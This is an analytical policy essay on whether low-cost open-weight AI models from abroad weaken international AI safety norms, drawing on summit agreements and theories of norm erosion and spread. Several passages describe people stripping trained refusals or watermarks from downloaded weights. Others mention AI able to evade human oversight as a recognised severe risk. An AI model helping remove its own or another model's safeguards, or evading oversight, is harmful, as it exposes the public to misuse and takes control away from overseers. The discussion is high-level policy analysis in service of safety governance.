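# Whether low-cost open-weight AI models from abroad undermine international AI safety norms

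## Open-weight models, the safety norms at stake, and what would count as undermining them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. As of late 2026, the most capable models are closed and come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading open-weight models, mostly from China, trail them by some months and usually cost much less to use.

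Since 2023, governments and AI companies have agreed on safety norms, meaning shared expectations about how developers and states should handle the risks of advanced AI. Most of these norms are voluntary, and many of the practices behind them assume that a developer can see what its customers do and step in. Low-cost open-weight models from companies outside the agreements might weaken the norms, but such companies could also come to follow them. Whether the models undermine the norms depends partly on what counts as undermining.

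### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses, in a very long series of multiplications and additions, to turn input into output. Setting them through training is very expensive. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by continuing the training on their own data. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and much of the code private, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source", which in ordinary software implies full transparency.

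With a closed model, every request passes through machines that the developer or host controls. Staff can automatically filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse, close an account, or replace the model overnight. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator of AI models, states that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options.

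- Monitoring stops, because a copy on a private server sends nothing back. The developer cannot see misuse or trace it to a person.
- Banning users stops, because a downloaded model needs no account.
- Patching becomes optional. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the old file goes on working and only those who want the fix will install it.
- Withdrawal becomes impossible, since people can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely.

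A model's trained refusals (its learned habit of declining harmful requests) are stored in its weights, and UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily. Safety training can also be weakened without bad intent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, one of the main Chinese developers, so the concern does not come only from competitors abroad. It also notes that users can remove any watermark meant to label AI-made content.

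Licence terms still formally apply after a model's weights are published, but users may not follow them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted open-weight models from the American company Meta, although Meta's licence forbade it.

Two things limit how much control developers lose when they release a model's weights. First, the biggest models are hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Second, many customers never download the weights. Moonshot can monitor or ban anyone who pays to use Kimi K3 on its servers, just as the developer of a closed model can with its customers.

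The developer of an open-weight model has full control only before release. In October 2026, for example, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of its next model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Opening a model is irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that open-weight developers should set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests, because no later measure will compensate for a mistake.

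Even so, releasing weights openly can be worthwhile. UK AISI lists several benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a base model that no provider can alter or discontinue, and some kinds of safety research that require access to the weights. Tse and colleagues add offline use and fine-tuning for languages that large companies neglect. A safety norm that simply stopped such releases would sacrifice considerable benefits, and people in poorer countries would bear a good part of the loss.

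### Who supplies the leading models

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly. They include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The brief reproduces a ranking of open-weight models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers. On 4 December 2025, Chinese developers held 23 of the top 25 places, while the French company Mistral and OpenAI held one each. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but gaming alone probably doesn't explain so wide a margin.

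The main releases came in this order:

- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, a model that reasons step by step, under a licence that allows almost any use. The shock to investors produces the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, at the chip maker Nvidia.
- June 2025: Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, publishes the weights of Ernie 4.5.
- July 2025: Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2.
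- Spring 2026: DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters.
- June 2026: Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 in the middle of the month and publishes its weights on the 27th.

Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Chinese models also appeal on price. Artificial Analysis estimated that running one of its tests cost an average of $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 86 cents for Kimi K3 and 3 cents for DeepSeek's small V4-Flash, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark*. In November 2026 Moonshot published the full weights of a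 successor to Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

Which models count as "from abroad" depends on where the regulator is. For a regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and Mistral's models are as foreign as DeepSeek's, and copies of any of them are equally impossible to recall. If the problem is publishing the weights, it exists regardless of which country a model comes from.

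### What governments and companies have agreed

Six expectations recur in international discussions of AI safety. Most go back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and its successor in Seoul in May 2024.

| Norm | Where the parties set it down | Who agreed | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul company commitments | 28 countries and the EU at first, including China and the US; 20 companies, three of them Chinese | No |
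| Publish the results | Seoul company commitments, with exceptions for sensitive detail | The same 20 companies | No |
| Publish a frontier safety framework (a policy on which capabilities a developer tests for and what it does on finding them) | Seoul company commitments | The same 20 companies | No, except under some domestic laws |
| Keep safeguards in proportion to capability | Seoul company commitments; Seoul Ministerial Statement | The same 20 companies; 27 countries and the EU, without China | No |
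| Report incidents | Only faintly in the Seoul company commitments | The same 20 companies | No, except under some domestic laws |
| Keep humans in control | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | As above for each text | No |

The relevant domestic laws are mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. None of the six has an inspector or a penalty at the international level.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has broad membership but imposes few obligations. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through measures including testing and evaluation. They encouraged openness about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, and singled out two dangers, misuse and "issues of control". They set no deadline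 and no level of risk at which a developer should stop. The declaration does not mention open weights. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reports that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the summit and said that Beijing was ready to help build an international governance framework.

Companies went further in Seoul with the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents), the most detailed international code in the summit series. Signatories promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and say in advance what they will do when a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was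 to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France. The text is much weaker on incidents. Signatories will "work toward information sharing" and give outsiders incentives to report flaws, but they have no duty to disclose what went wrong.

Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. Meta and Mistral also signed, so developers of open-weight models were among the original signatories. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the California start-up Magic. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Meituan and Moonshot AI are not on the original list or among those additions. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, was therefore the only developer in the release line above that had signed.

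The wording leaves two openings for open-weight models. First, the signatories limited their promises to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a model that trails the best closed ones by half a year falls outside, even if it can do everything that worried people about the best closed model six months earlier. A looser reading, under which "most advanced models" covers a leading group, would include Kimi K3. Nobody has the authority to settle which reading is right. Second, the signatories promised strong security controls only for unreleased weights, so deliberately publishing weights breaks no promise. They do still have to judge risk by foreseeable misuse and by how well their mitigations work. An honest assessment of those would have to assume that somebody will remove the model's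 refusals.

Fewer governments joined the agreements at Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU adopted a Ministerial Statement a day later; China joined neither. The ministers aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. According to the UK government, their examples of severe risk were AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight.

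The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such agreement. According to Özcan and colleagues, its declaration had 64 signatories and endorsed open-source AI for the public, but did not address the particular problems of advanced models. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Fortune (2026) reported that both the US and China endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi a year later, but that declaration required little. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), from the digital-policy project CADE, lists 91 endorsing countries and organisations and seven themes, including skills, energy and access to computing. The theme of trustworthy AI led to a voluntary platform for sharing technical resources and good practice.

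The United Nations track, which has the widest membership, brought 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the recurring themes in Geneva were unequal access to AI, capacity in developing countries, human rights and the protection of children. The UN's separate scientific panel has been more pointed, and Tse and colleagues cite its preliminary report for the view that the world urgently needs shared risk thresholds.

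China's government signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, so the common description of these norms as something the West negotiated and China ignores is only partly right. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 a group of 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made a domestic safety pledge that includes testing. China Media Project argues, however, that "safety" in that setting puts the political security of the state first. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and promoted China's new cooperation body, WAICO, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The common description fits best for the Seoul thresholds, because China's government was absent there and most of the developers that now matter did not sign.

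There is hardly any norm on publishing weights as such for a release to break. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still found no agreed risk thresholds specific to open weights. But agreement about the problem is growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

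### Four ways to undermine a norm

People who say that foreign open-weight models undermine safety norms may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. Defection: parties that accepted the norm stop complying with it.
2. Non-adoption: suppliers outside the norm do not take it up.
3. Dilution: the parties rewrite the norm so that it asks less of them.
4. Bypass: everyone bound by the norm complies, and the harm it was meant to prevent happens anyway.

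To show defection, one needs a promise, a later failure to keep it, and some reason to think that foreign competition caused the failure. The failure is hard to establish because the promises are loose. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, but that framework contained no commitment to publish one. The Seoul commitments do call for public transparency about how a company carries them out, with exceptions, so a critic could call the omission a breach and Meta could deny it. Even if the critic is right, a cheaper Chinese model is only one of several possible causes, and Meta might have done the same without a rival.

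A developer's conduct is better evidence of whether it has adopted a safety norm than its signature, because a company can sign and do little, or run the tests without signing. The relevant conduct is what the developer examined before release, what it published, and whether it held anything back. If DeepSeek never accepted the Seoul commitments, its absence in 2024 left a gap in coverage but did little damage while its models were well behind. The same absence becomes serious once a non-signatory's model is good enough that customers or criminals choose it over a signatory's. This movement of users to a supplier that does not follow a norm is called displacement.

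Safety norms appear to have lost content from one summit text to another. Ministers in Seoul wanted shared thresholds for severe risks, whereas the governments in New Delhi settled for voluntary platforms. It is much less clear that open-weight models contributed to this change. The Paris summit came only a few weeks after R1, but the two governments missing from its declaration were the US, where the leading closed models are developed, and the UK, which started the summits. A summit's focus can also shift toward development and access because more countries attend and want other things from it. Better evidence that foreign models were responsible would be a company or government saying on record that it loosened a rule because of them.

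Safety norms can be bypassed even when every company follows them. Suppose a closed developer finds that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and adds filters and account checks as its framework requires. Some months later, another company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, which on a strict reading of the Seoul text no longer counts as frontier AI. An attacker downloads the weights and removes the refusals. Based on its cyber tests, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail comparable closed models by four to seven months, and it treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare. Showing that such a release caused harm requires more than the availability of a capable model. It requires recorded damage, a reasonable link to the model, and an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models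 and tools.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A Chinese developer could publish a safety framework, test carefully and report the results, which would count against the claim of non-adoption, and then release weights that someone uses to cause harm. The norms could spread to new suppliers while protecting people less than before. For each claim, it helps to ask whether the same release from Mistral or OpenAI would have had the same effect. If so, the cause is open publication, and a remedy aimed only at Chinese companies would not address it.

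## Theories of how outside suppliers weaken or spread norms

Most theory relevant to foreign AI suppliers comes from work on other subjects, such as disease control, pollution rules, women's suffrage and whaling. Economists who study shared costs often expect an outsider to weaken a norm, but scholars of trade and diplomacy have described cases in which outsiders adopted it. None of these theories predicts the same result everywhere, so it matters under which conditions each one fails.

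### Free riding and the weakest link

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Protection from AI-assisted attacks is partly a public good, because each developer pays for its own safeguards but much of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. Each developer therefore has a reason to do less than its share and rely on the rest, which economists call free riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI companies. One careless company could cause an accident that ruins the whole industry but would bear only part of the loss, so self-interested companies will take much less care than would be efficient. They also can't easily fix this among themselves, because they would have to trust each other, make credible promises and comply with antitrust law.

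How much free riding to expect depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) compared three rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Suppose three developers build safeguards of strength 8, 8 and 2. Overall protection is 18 if it is the sum of their efforts, 2 if it depends on the weakest, and 8 if it depends on the strongest.

Hirshleifer found that people free ride less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that cuts its own effort loses protection too, because nobody else's effort can make up for the cut. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games with all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

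This fairly hopeful result fails when one party can't contribute or doesn't care about the good. The others then gain nothing from staying at 8, and their best response is to drop to 2. A single outsider can therefore erode a norm even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Outside help can sometimes repair the weak link. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox, and the campaign depended on others paying for them. Theory suggests that the others should have paid readily, since the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, but money was hard to find and the campaign nearly failed.

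AI safety fits the weakest-link rule only in part. An attacker can choose the least guarded model, but it has to be capable enough for the task, so a careless developer with a poor model does little damage. Some safety work follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory publishes a better way to test for dangerous capabilities, everyone can use it, and Hirshleifer's result implies that too few will fund such research. The weakest-link account applies best to misuse by people who are able and willing to switch models.

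### A worked example of displacement

Switching of this kind is displacement, and simple arithmetic shows how it can defeat a norm that nobody has broken. All the numbers here are invented. Let N be the number of malicious attempts, b the share that closed models block, s the share of attempts that moves to an unguarded model, and k that model's usefulness relative to the frontier. Then:

harm = N[(1 − s)(1 − b) + s × k]

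The first term counts the attempts that stay with closed models and get through. The second counts those that move, which meet no safeguards but have a somewhat worse tool. With 1,000 attempts, the results are:

| Share that moves (s) | Share blocked by closed models (b) | Usefulness of the unguarded model (k) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 115 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 310 |
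| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 286 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 150 |

Harm rises from 50 to 310 when 40% of the attempts move to the unguarded model, even though every party to the norm complies. The closed developers can do little about this, because raising their blocking rate from 95% to 99% removes only 24 of the 310. If the unguarded model were less useful, the total would fall by more than half.

Attackers switching to the unguarded model makes things worse only if k is greater than 1 − b, which is 0.05 here. If closed models blocked 30% of attempts, an unguarded model with k = 0.7 would add nothing, because attackers would do equally well by staying. The prediction therefore fails if safeguards on closed models are weak, if attackers rarely switch, or if the unguarded model is bad at the task. The formula also doesn't account for new attackers, whom a free and private model might attract, raising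 N, or for weaknesses that defenders might fix in the months before its release. It also doesn't subtract what attackers could do without AI, which matters for marginal risk.

### The race to the bottom

Another theory is the regulatory race to the bottom, or Delaware effect, in which governments cut their rules to attract business (Wikipedia, *California effect*, 2018). Applied to AI, a government would loosen duties on its own developers so that they could keep up with cheaper foreign rivals.

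The popular theory of a regulatory race to the bottom has a poor record. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an introduction to ten essays on globalisation and national regulation, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the theory dispute it. The essays found that countries' rules often stayed different or became stricter. A race is unlikely when compliance is a small part of a company's costs, or when a rule applies to everything sold in a country, because companies can't avoid such a rule by moving their headquarters. The essays mainly concern ordinary consumer and environmental rules, where governments face less pressure to compete. Governments may be more tempted to loosen rules on AI because they consider leading in it militarily and economically important.

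### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers that cut safety to finish first. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

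A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster if it wins. For n teams with enmity e, the two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

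The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage over the second team, and let e be enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing to another. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which is worthwhile only if its dislike of losing outweighs the added risk. The highest safety level at which the leader can still hold its place is Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. A follower can thus make the leader less careful without overtaking it.

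People often use this reasoning to argue that Chinese competition makes American companies less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the race argument to the two countries and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. In the public-information version of the model, however, only the nearest rival affects the leader's choice. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If another American company is right behind the leader, a Chinese developer that moves from nine months behind to four does not change the leader's choice.

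That conclusion depends on Armstrong and colleagues' simplifying assumption that all teams have the same enmity. Suppose an American rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader could maintain a safety level of 0.6 against the American company but only 0.5 against the Chinese one. A competitor that is further behind can therefore limit the leader's safety level more than a closer one if it minds losing much more.

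The model doesn't predict erosion when capability matters far more than the speed gained by skipping precautions, or when enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could reduce enmity. Publishing weights is a form of sharing, so it may make rivals less hostile while also reducing the leader's advantage, and the model alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Extra competitors can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions.

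The model also assumes that the race happens only once and has one winner, and that only the winner's safety matters. But an open-weight AI model can cause harm even if it ranks third or tenth. Companies also compete again with each new release, so they can respond to one another's restraint.

Results from newer theoretical models vary more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. It also describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share the same risk of disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low and don't race when it is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that self-interest alone can lead to a moratorium. The model includes how much better it is for a state to win safely than to lose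 safely. If the difference is small, a state gains little by taking risks to get ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals generally raises the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back together. These results can both be true, because a leader in a single race uses information to judge how close the threat is, while rivals in a continuing relationship need it to check that others are keeping an agreement. Public benchmarks and downloadable weights could therefore raise the danger or make joint restraint easier.

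*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such races. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all helped explain unsafe choices, so a taste for risk was not the only cause. The experiment supports the mechanism, but its players, unlike companies, had no lawyers, customers or regulators.

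*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed the AI safety and AI ethics literatures and found that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions. These papers mainly disagree about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

### When a developer keeps its safeguards

A second invented example shows when competition should change a company's decision about complying with a norm. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 5 and bring it benefits worth 15, through fewer incidents, less legal risk and more trust from business customers. Without competition, the developer gains 10 by complying.

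- A rival without safeguards takes sales worth 3. The developer still gains 7 and complies.
- A cheap and nearly equal substitute takes sales worth 20. Complying now leaves the developer 10 worse off, so it defects.
- A large market demands the norm of every supplier. The substitute must adopt safeguards or leave, the lost sales fall back to around 3, and the developer complies again.

The developer's choice changes once the loss exceeds 10, so a foreign rival might have no visible effect for years and then a sudden one as its models improve. The market rule can work without covering the whole world. If 12 of the 20 in threatened sales are in the regulated market, the remaining loss is 8 and the developer still gains by complying. If only 6 are there, the loss is 14, and the developer would prefer to keep the safeguards only for that market.

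Free riding could lead a developer to drop safeguards. If the developer kept only 4 of the 15 in benefits and the rest went to outsiders, it would drop safeguards costing 5 even without competition, so blaming the foreign rival would be a mistake.

### Markets that pull standards upward

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* that trade can push countries towards stricter rules, because companies that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its standards. He called this the California effect. Greenhill and co-authors tested the idea on workers' collective rights and found that a country's labour rights depended on those of its trading partners rather than on its overall openness to trade. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer's foreign sales would bring stricter practices only if its customers were in countries that demand them.

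*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the European Union often sets standards for the world without other governments' consent. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford distinguished two forms of this effect. The de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules everywhere because one version is cheaper or simpler than several. The de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rules into their own law, sometimes after lobbying by local companies that already comply.

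The theory has five conditions, and a jurisdiction needs all of them:

1. It has a large consumer market that companies can't afford to leave.
2. It has the institutions to write and enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, whereas capital can.
5. Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to make different versions for different markets.

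*Even Giants* (2022) defines the second condition, regulatory capacity, as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules, and argues that a large market without it has only latent power. An AI law that requires dangerous-capability tests would have little effect abroad if the regulator couldn't tell a serious test from a poor one.

The fifth condition applies more to some AI safety practices than to others. Training a separate model for each region is expensive, and a published weight file is the same everywhere, so whatever a developer does before release, such as testing or removing dangerous material from the training data, tends to reach all users. Filters and account checks on a hosted service are much easier to vary by country. The Brussels effect should therefore spread pre-release practices better than later ones. This helps with open weights because filters and account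 checks no longer apply once a user downloads the model.

The Brussels Effect theory applies less well to models that are given away. A developer outside the EU can publish a file and earn nothing from the Europeans who download it, so the threat of losing the European market matters only if the developer also sells subscriptions or hosting there. That threat does not restrain a criminal who has a copy. Strictness alone also does not make a rule spread. Bradford points out that technology companies have not adopted China's stricter rules on online speech worldwide, because their users do not share the values behind them. In 2021, Bradford thought that a comparable "Beijing Effect" might come about in some form, but that an EU-style version would take a long time and require China to open its market.

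*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies deliberately create the necessary market power by forming a coalition that admits only AI services with verifiable safety, so that suppliers compete on safety. The paper also accepts that open-weight models already in circulation have considerable potential for harm and that a border measure cannot recall them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) sides with critics who call such pressure coercive, since people in other countries have to live with rules they had no say in and that may ignore local conditions. That objection could become a practical problem if it led those countries to welcome suppliers outside the coalition.

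### The norm life cycle and its tipping point

States sometimes adopt a norm that brings them no commercial gain. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how this happens in three stages. First, committed people and organisations persuade some states to adopt a new standard of proper behaviour. Once enough states have done so, others follow quickly in a "norm cascade". Finally, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

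Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples. The first 20 states took from 1848 to 1930 to grant it, mostly under pressure from domestic movements. About 48 more followed in the next two decades, many without that pressure. They attribute such cascades to governments' wish to appear legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. They suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have accepted it, but admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

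A third of the United Nations' 193 member states is about 64. The Bletchley and Seoul texts each started with the support of fewer than half that many countries, and only the much less demanding New Delhi declaration has reached that number.

Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, although a cascade doesn't need every critical state. The ban on land mines gained more from the support of countries that made them than from the support of countries that didn't, and it spread even though the United States refused to join. For safety norms on advanced AI, the US and China are the obvious critical states, and wide support elsewhere would not make up for losing both.

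A norm's life cycle can stop at any stage. Norms spread better when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has a short, visible chain of causes. AI norms meet both conditions poorly, because terms such as "frontier" are disputed and the path from a published model to a victim may be long. The theory also mainly concerns states, while the companies that release models face competition and must satisfy shareholders.

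A state that breaks an accepted norm usually feels obliged to explain itself, as the United States did about its landmines in Korea, so an explanation can be evidence that the norm has some influence. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights without safety tests but gives reasons is acknowledging to some degree that testing is expected. If it sees no need to explain, the norm has probably not reached it.

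### Local versions of a norm

A norm may also change as it spreads. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004), a study of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), argues that local leaders often rework foreign norms to fit their own beliefs and institutions, a process it calls localisation. In the 1990s, ASEAN members adapted a European idea of common security and used it to build new regional talks. They largely rejected another proposal with foreign roots, for more involvement in each other's internal affairs, because it clashed with the group's basic rule of non-interference.

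Acharya expects localisation when local norms are still strong but inadequate for a new problem. Credible local people must promote the foreign idea and be able to attach it to something already accepted, and the result should raise the standing of local institutions. When these conditions are missing, local actors may reject the foreign norm. If their own norm has already lost its authority, they may instead replace it with the foreign one.

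China seems to meet several of the conditions. It already has strong rules on political content, a domestic pledge on AI safety, and local advocates such as Concordia AI. The theory implies that Chinese safety rules will combine tests for dangerous capabilities with the state's existing concern for political security. The norm will have spread in a form that protects people abroad if developers add political tests but still test whether models help with biological weapons. If they keep only the political tests, they will be using the word "safety" for something that has little in common with the original norm.

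Outsiders may prefer to write their own rules. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, Acharya describes how weaker states do this to protect their independence from more powerful ones. China may be sponsoring WAICO, the cooperation body founded in Shanghai, partly for this reason, although China is a great power and could also use the body to extend its influence. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* argues that local versions of norms often spread to other regions and back up to the international level, so Chinese practice could eventually change the norms that American and European governments first promoted.

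### When open dispute strengthens a norm

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that the effect of public disagreement on a norm depends on what people are disputing. Disputes about when a norm applies and what it requires usually make it more precise, while disputes about whether anyone should follow it tend to weaken it over time. Arguments about the responsibility to protect people from mass atrocities were mostly of the first kind and strengthened that norm. The norm against commercial whaling weakened as the dispute moved from how to apply the ban to whether the ban was right. Other scholars hold that any challenge weakens a norm a little.

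The argument over whether a model six months behind the leaders counts as "frontier" is about how to apply the Seoul commitments, and a clear answer would improve them even if the argument were bitter. It would be more serious if developers or governments said that pre-release testing was merely a way for rich countries to hold others back, because they would be denying the norm's authority.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, compared six cases and found the same general pattern, as long as disputes about how to apply a norm did not become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, critics turned against the norms themselves when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered instead. Both findings are worrying for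 the Seoul thresholds, because China's government is powerful and took no part in adopting them.

A challenge to one norm sometimes spreads to others. In *Contestation from Within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) compared African opposition to the duty to prosecute international crimes with American disputes over the ban on torture. The African challenge spread to the wider system of international criminal justice, but the American one did not spread to human rights generally. They attribute the difference mainly to hierarchy, which was much stronger in the criminal justice system and made its critics more frustrated. A dispute about open weights may therefore be easier to contain if the countries affected have a real say in the rules.

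The theory has a practical weakness because governments can change their arguments without changing their behaviour. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore also look at conduct, and consider a norm to be eroding when violations become widespread and others no longer describe them as violations. Statements of support would not preserve a testing norm that most developers ignored.

### What to look for

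The theories make different predictions about what researchers should find:

| Theory | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding and the weakest link | Careful developers reduce their safeguards to the level of the least careful capable rival | They keep strong safeguards while equally capable unguarded models circulate |
| Displacement | Attackers leave closed models after a capable open-weight release | Attackers mostly stay with closed models |
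| Regulatory race to the bottom | A government removes a safety duty and cites foreign competition | Governments add duties while foreign suppliers gain customers |
| AI race | Developers shorten safety testing when their lead shrinks | The time spent on testing has no relation to the lead |
| Trading up and the Brussels effect | Foreign developers that sell in strict markets apply the same practices worldwide | They make separate versions, or leave those markets |
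| Norm life cycle | States and developers adopt the norm without commercial or domestic pressure, and explain any exceptions | New suppliers ignore it and see no need to explain |
| Localisation | Local rules keep the central tests and add local priorities | Local rules keep the language of safety but drop the tests |
| Contestation | Disputes produce clearer definitions and better compliance | Critics reject the norm itself, and others stop objecting to breaches |

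Some findings would fit more than one row. A Chinese developer that publishes a safety framework may want European customers, international respect or its own government's approval. Comparing developers that sell in Europe with those that do not would help to separate market pressure from the other motives. If an American company shortens its tests, researchers would need to know which rival it was worried about, since that rival may also have been American.

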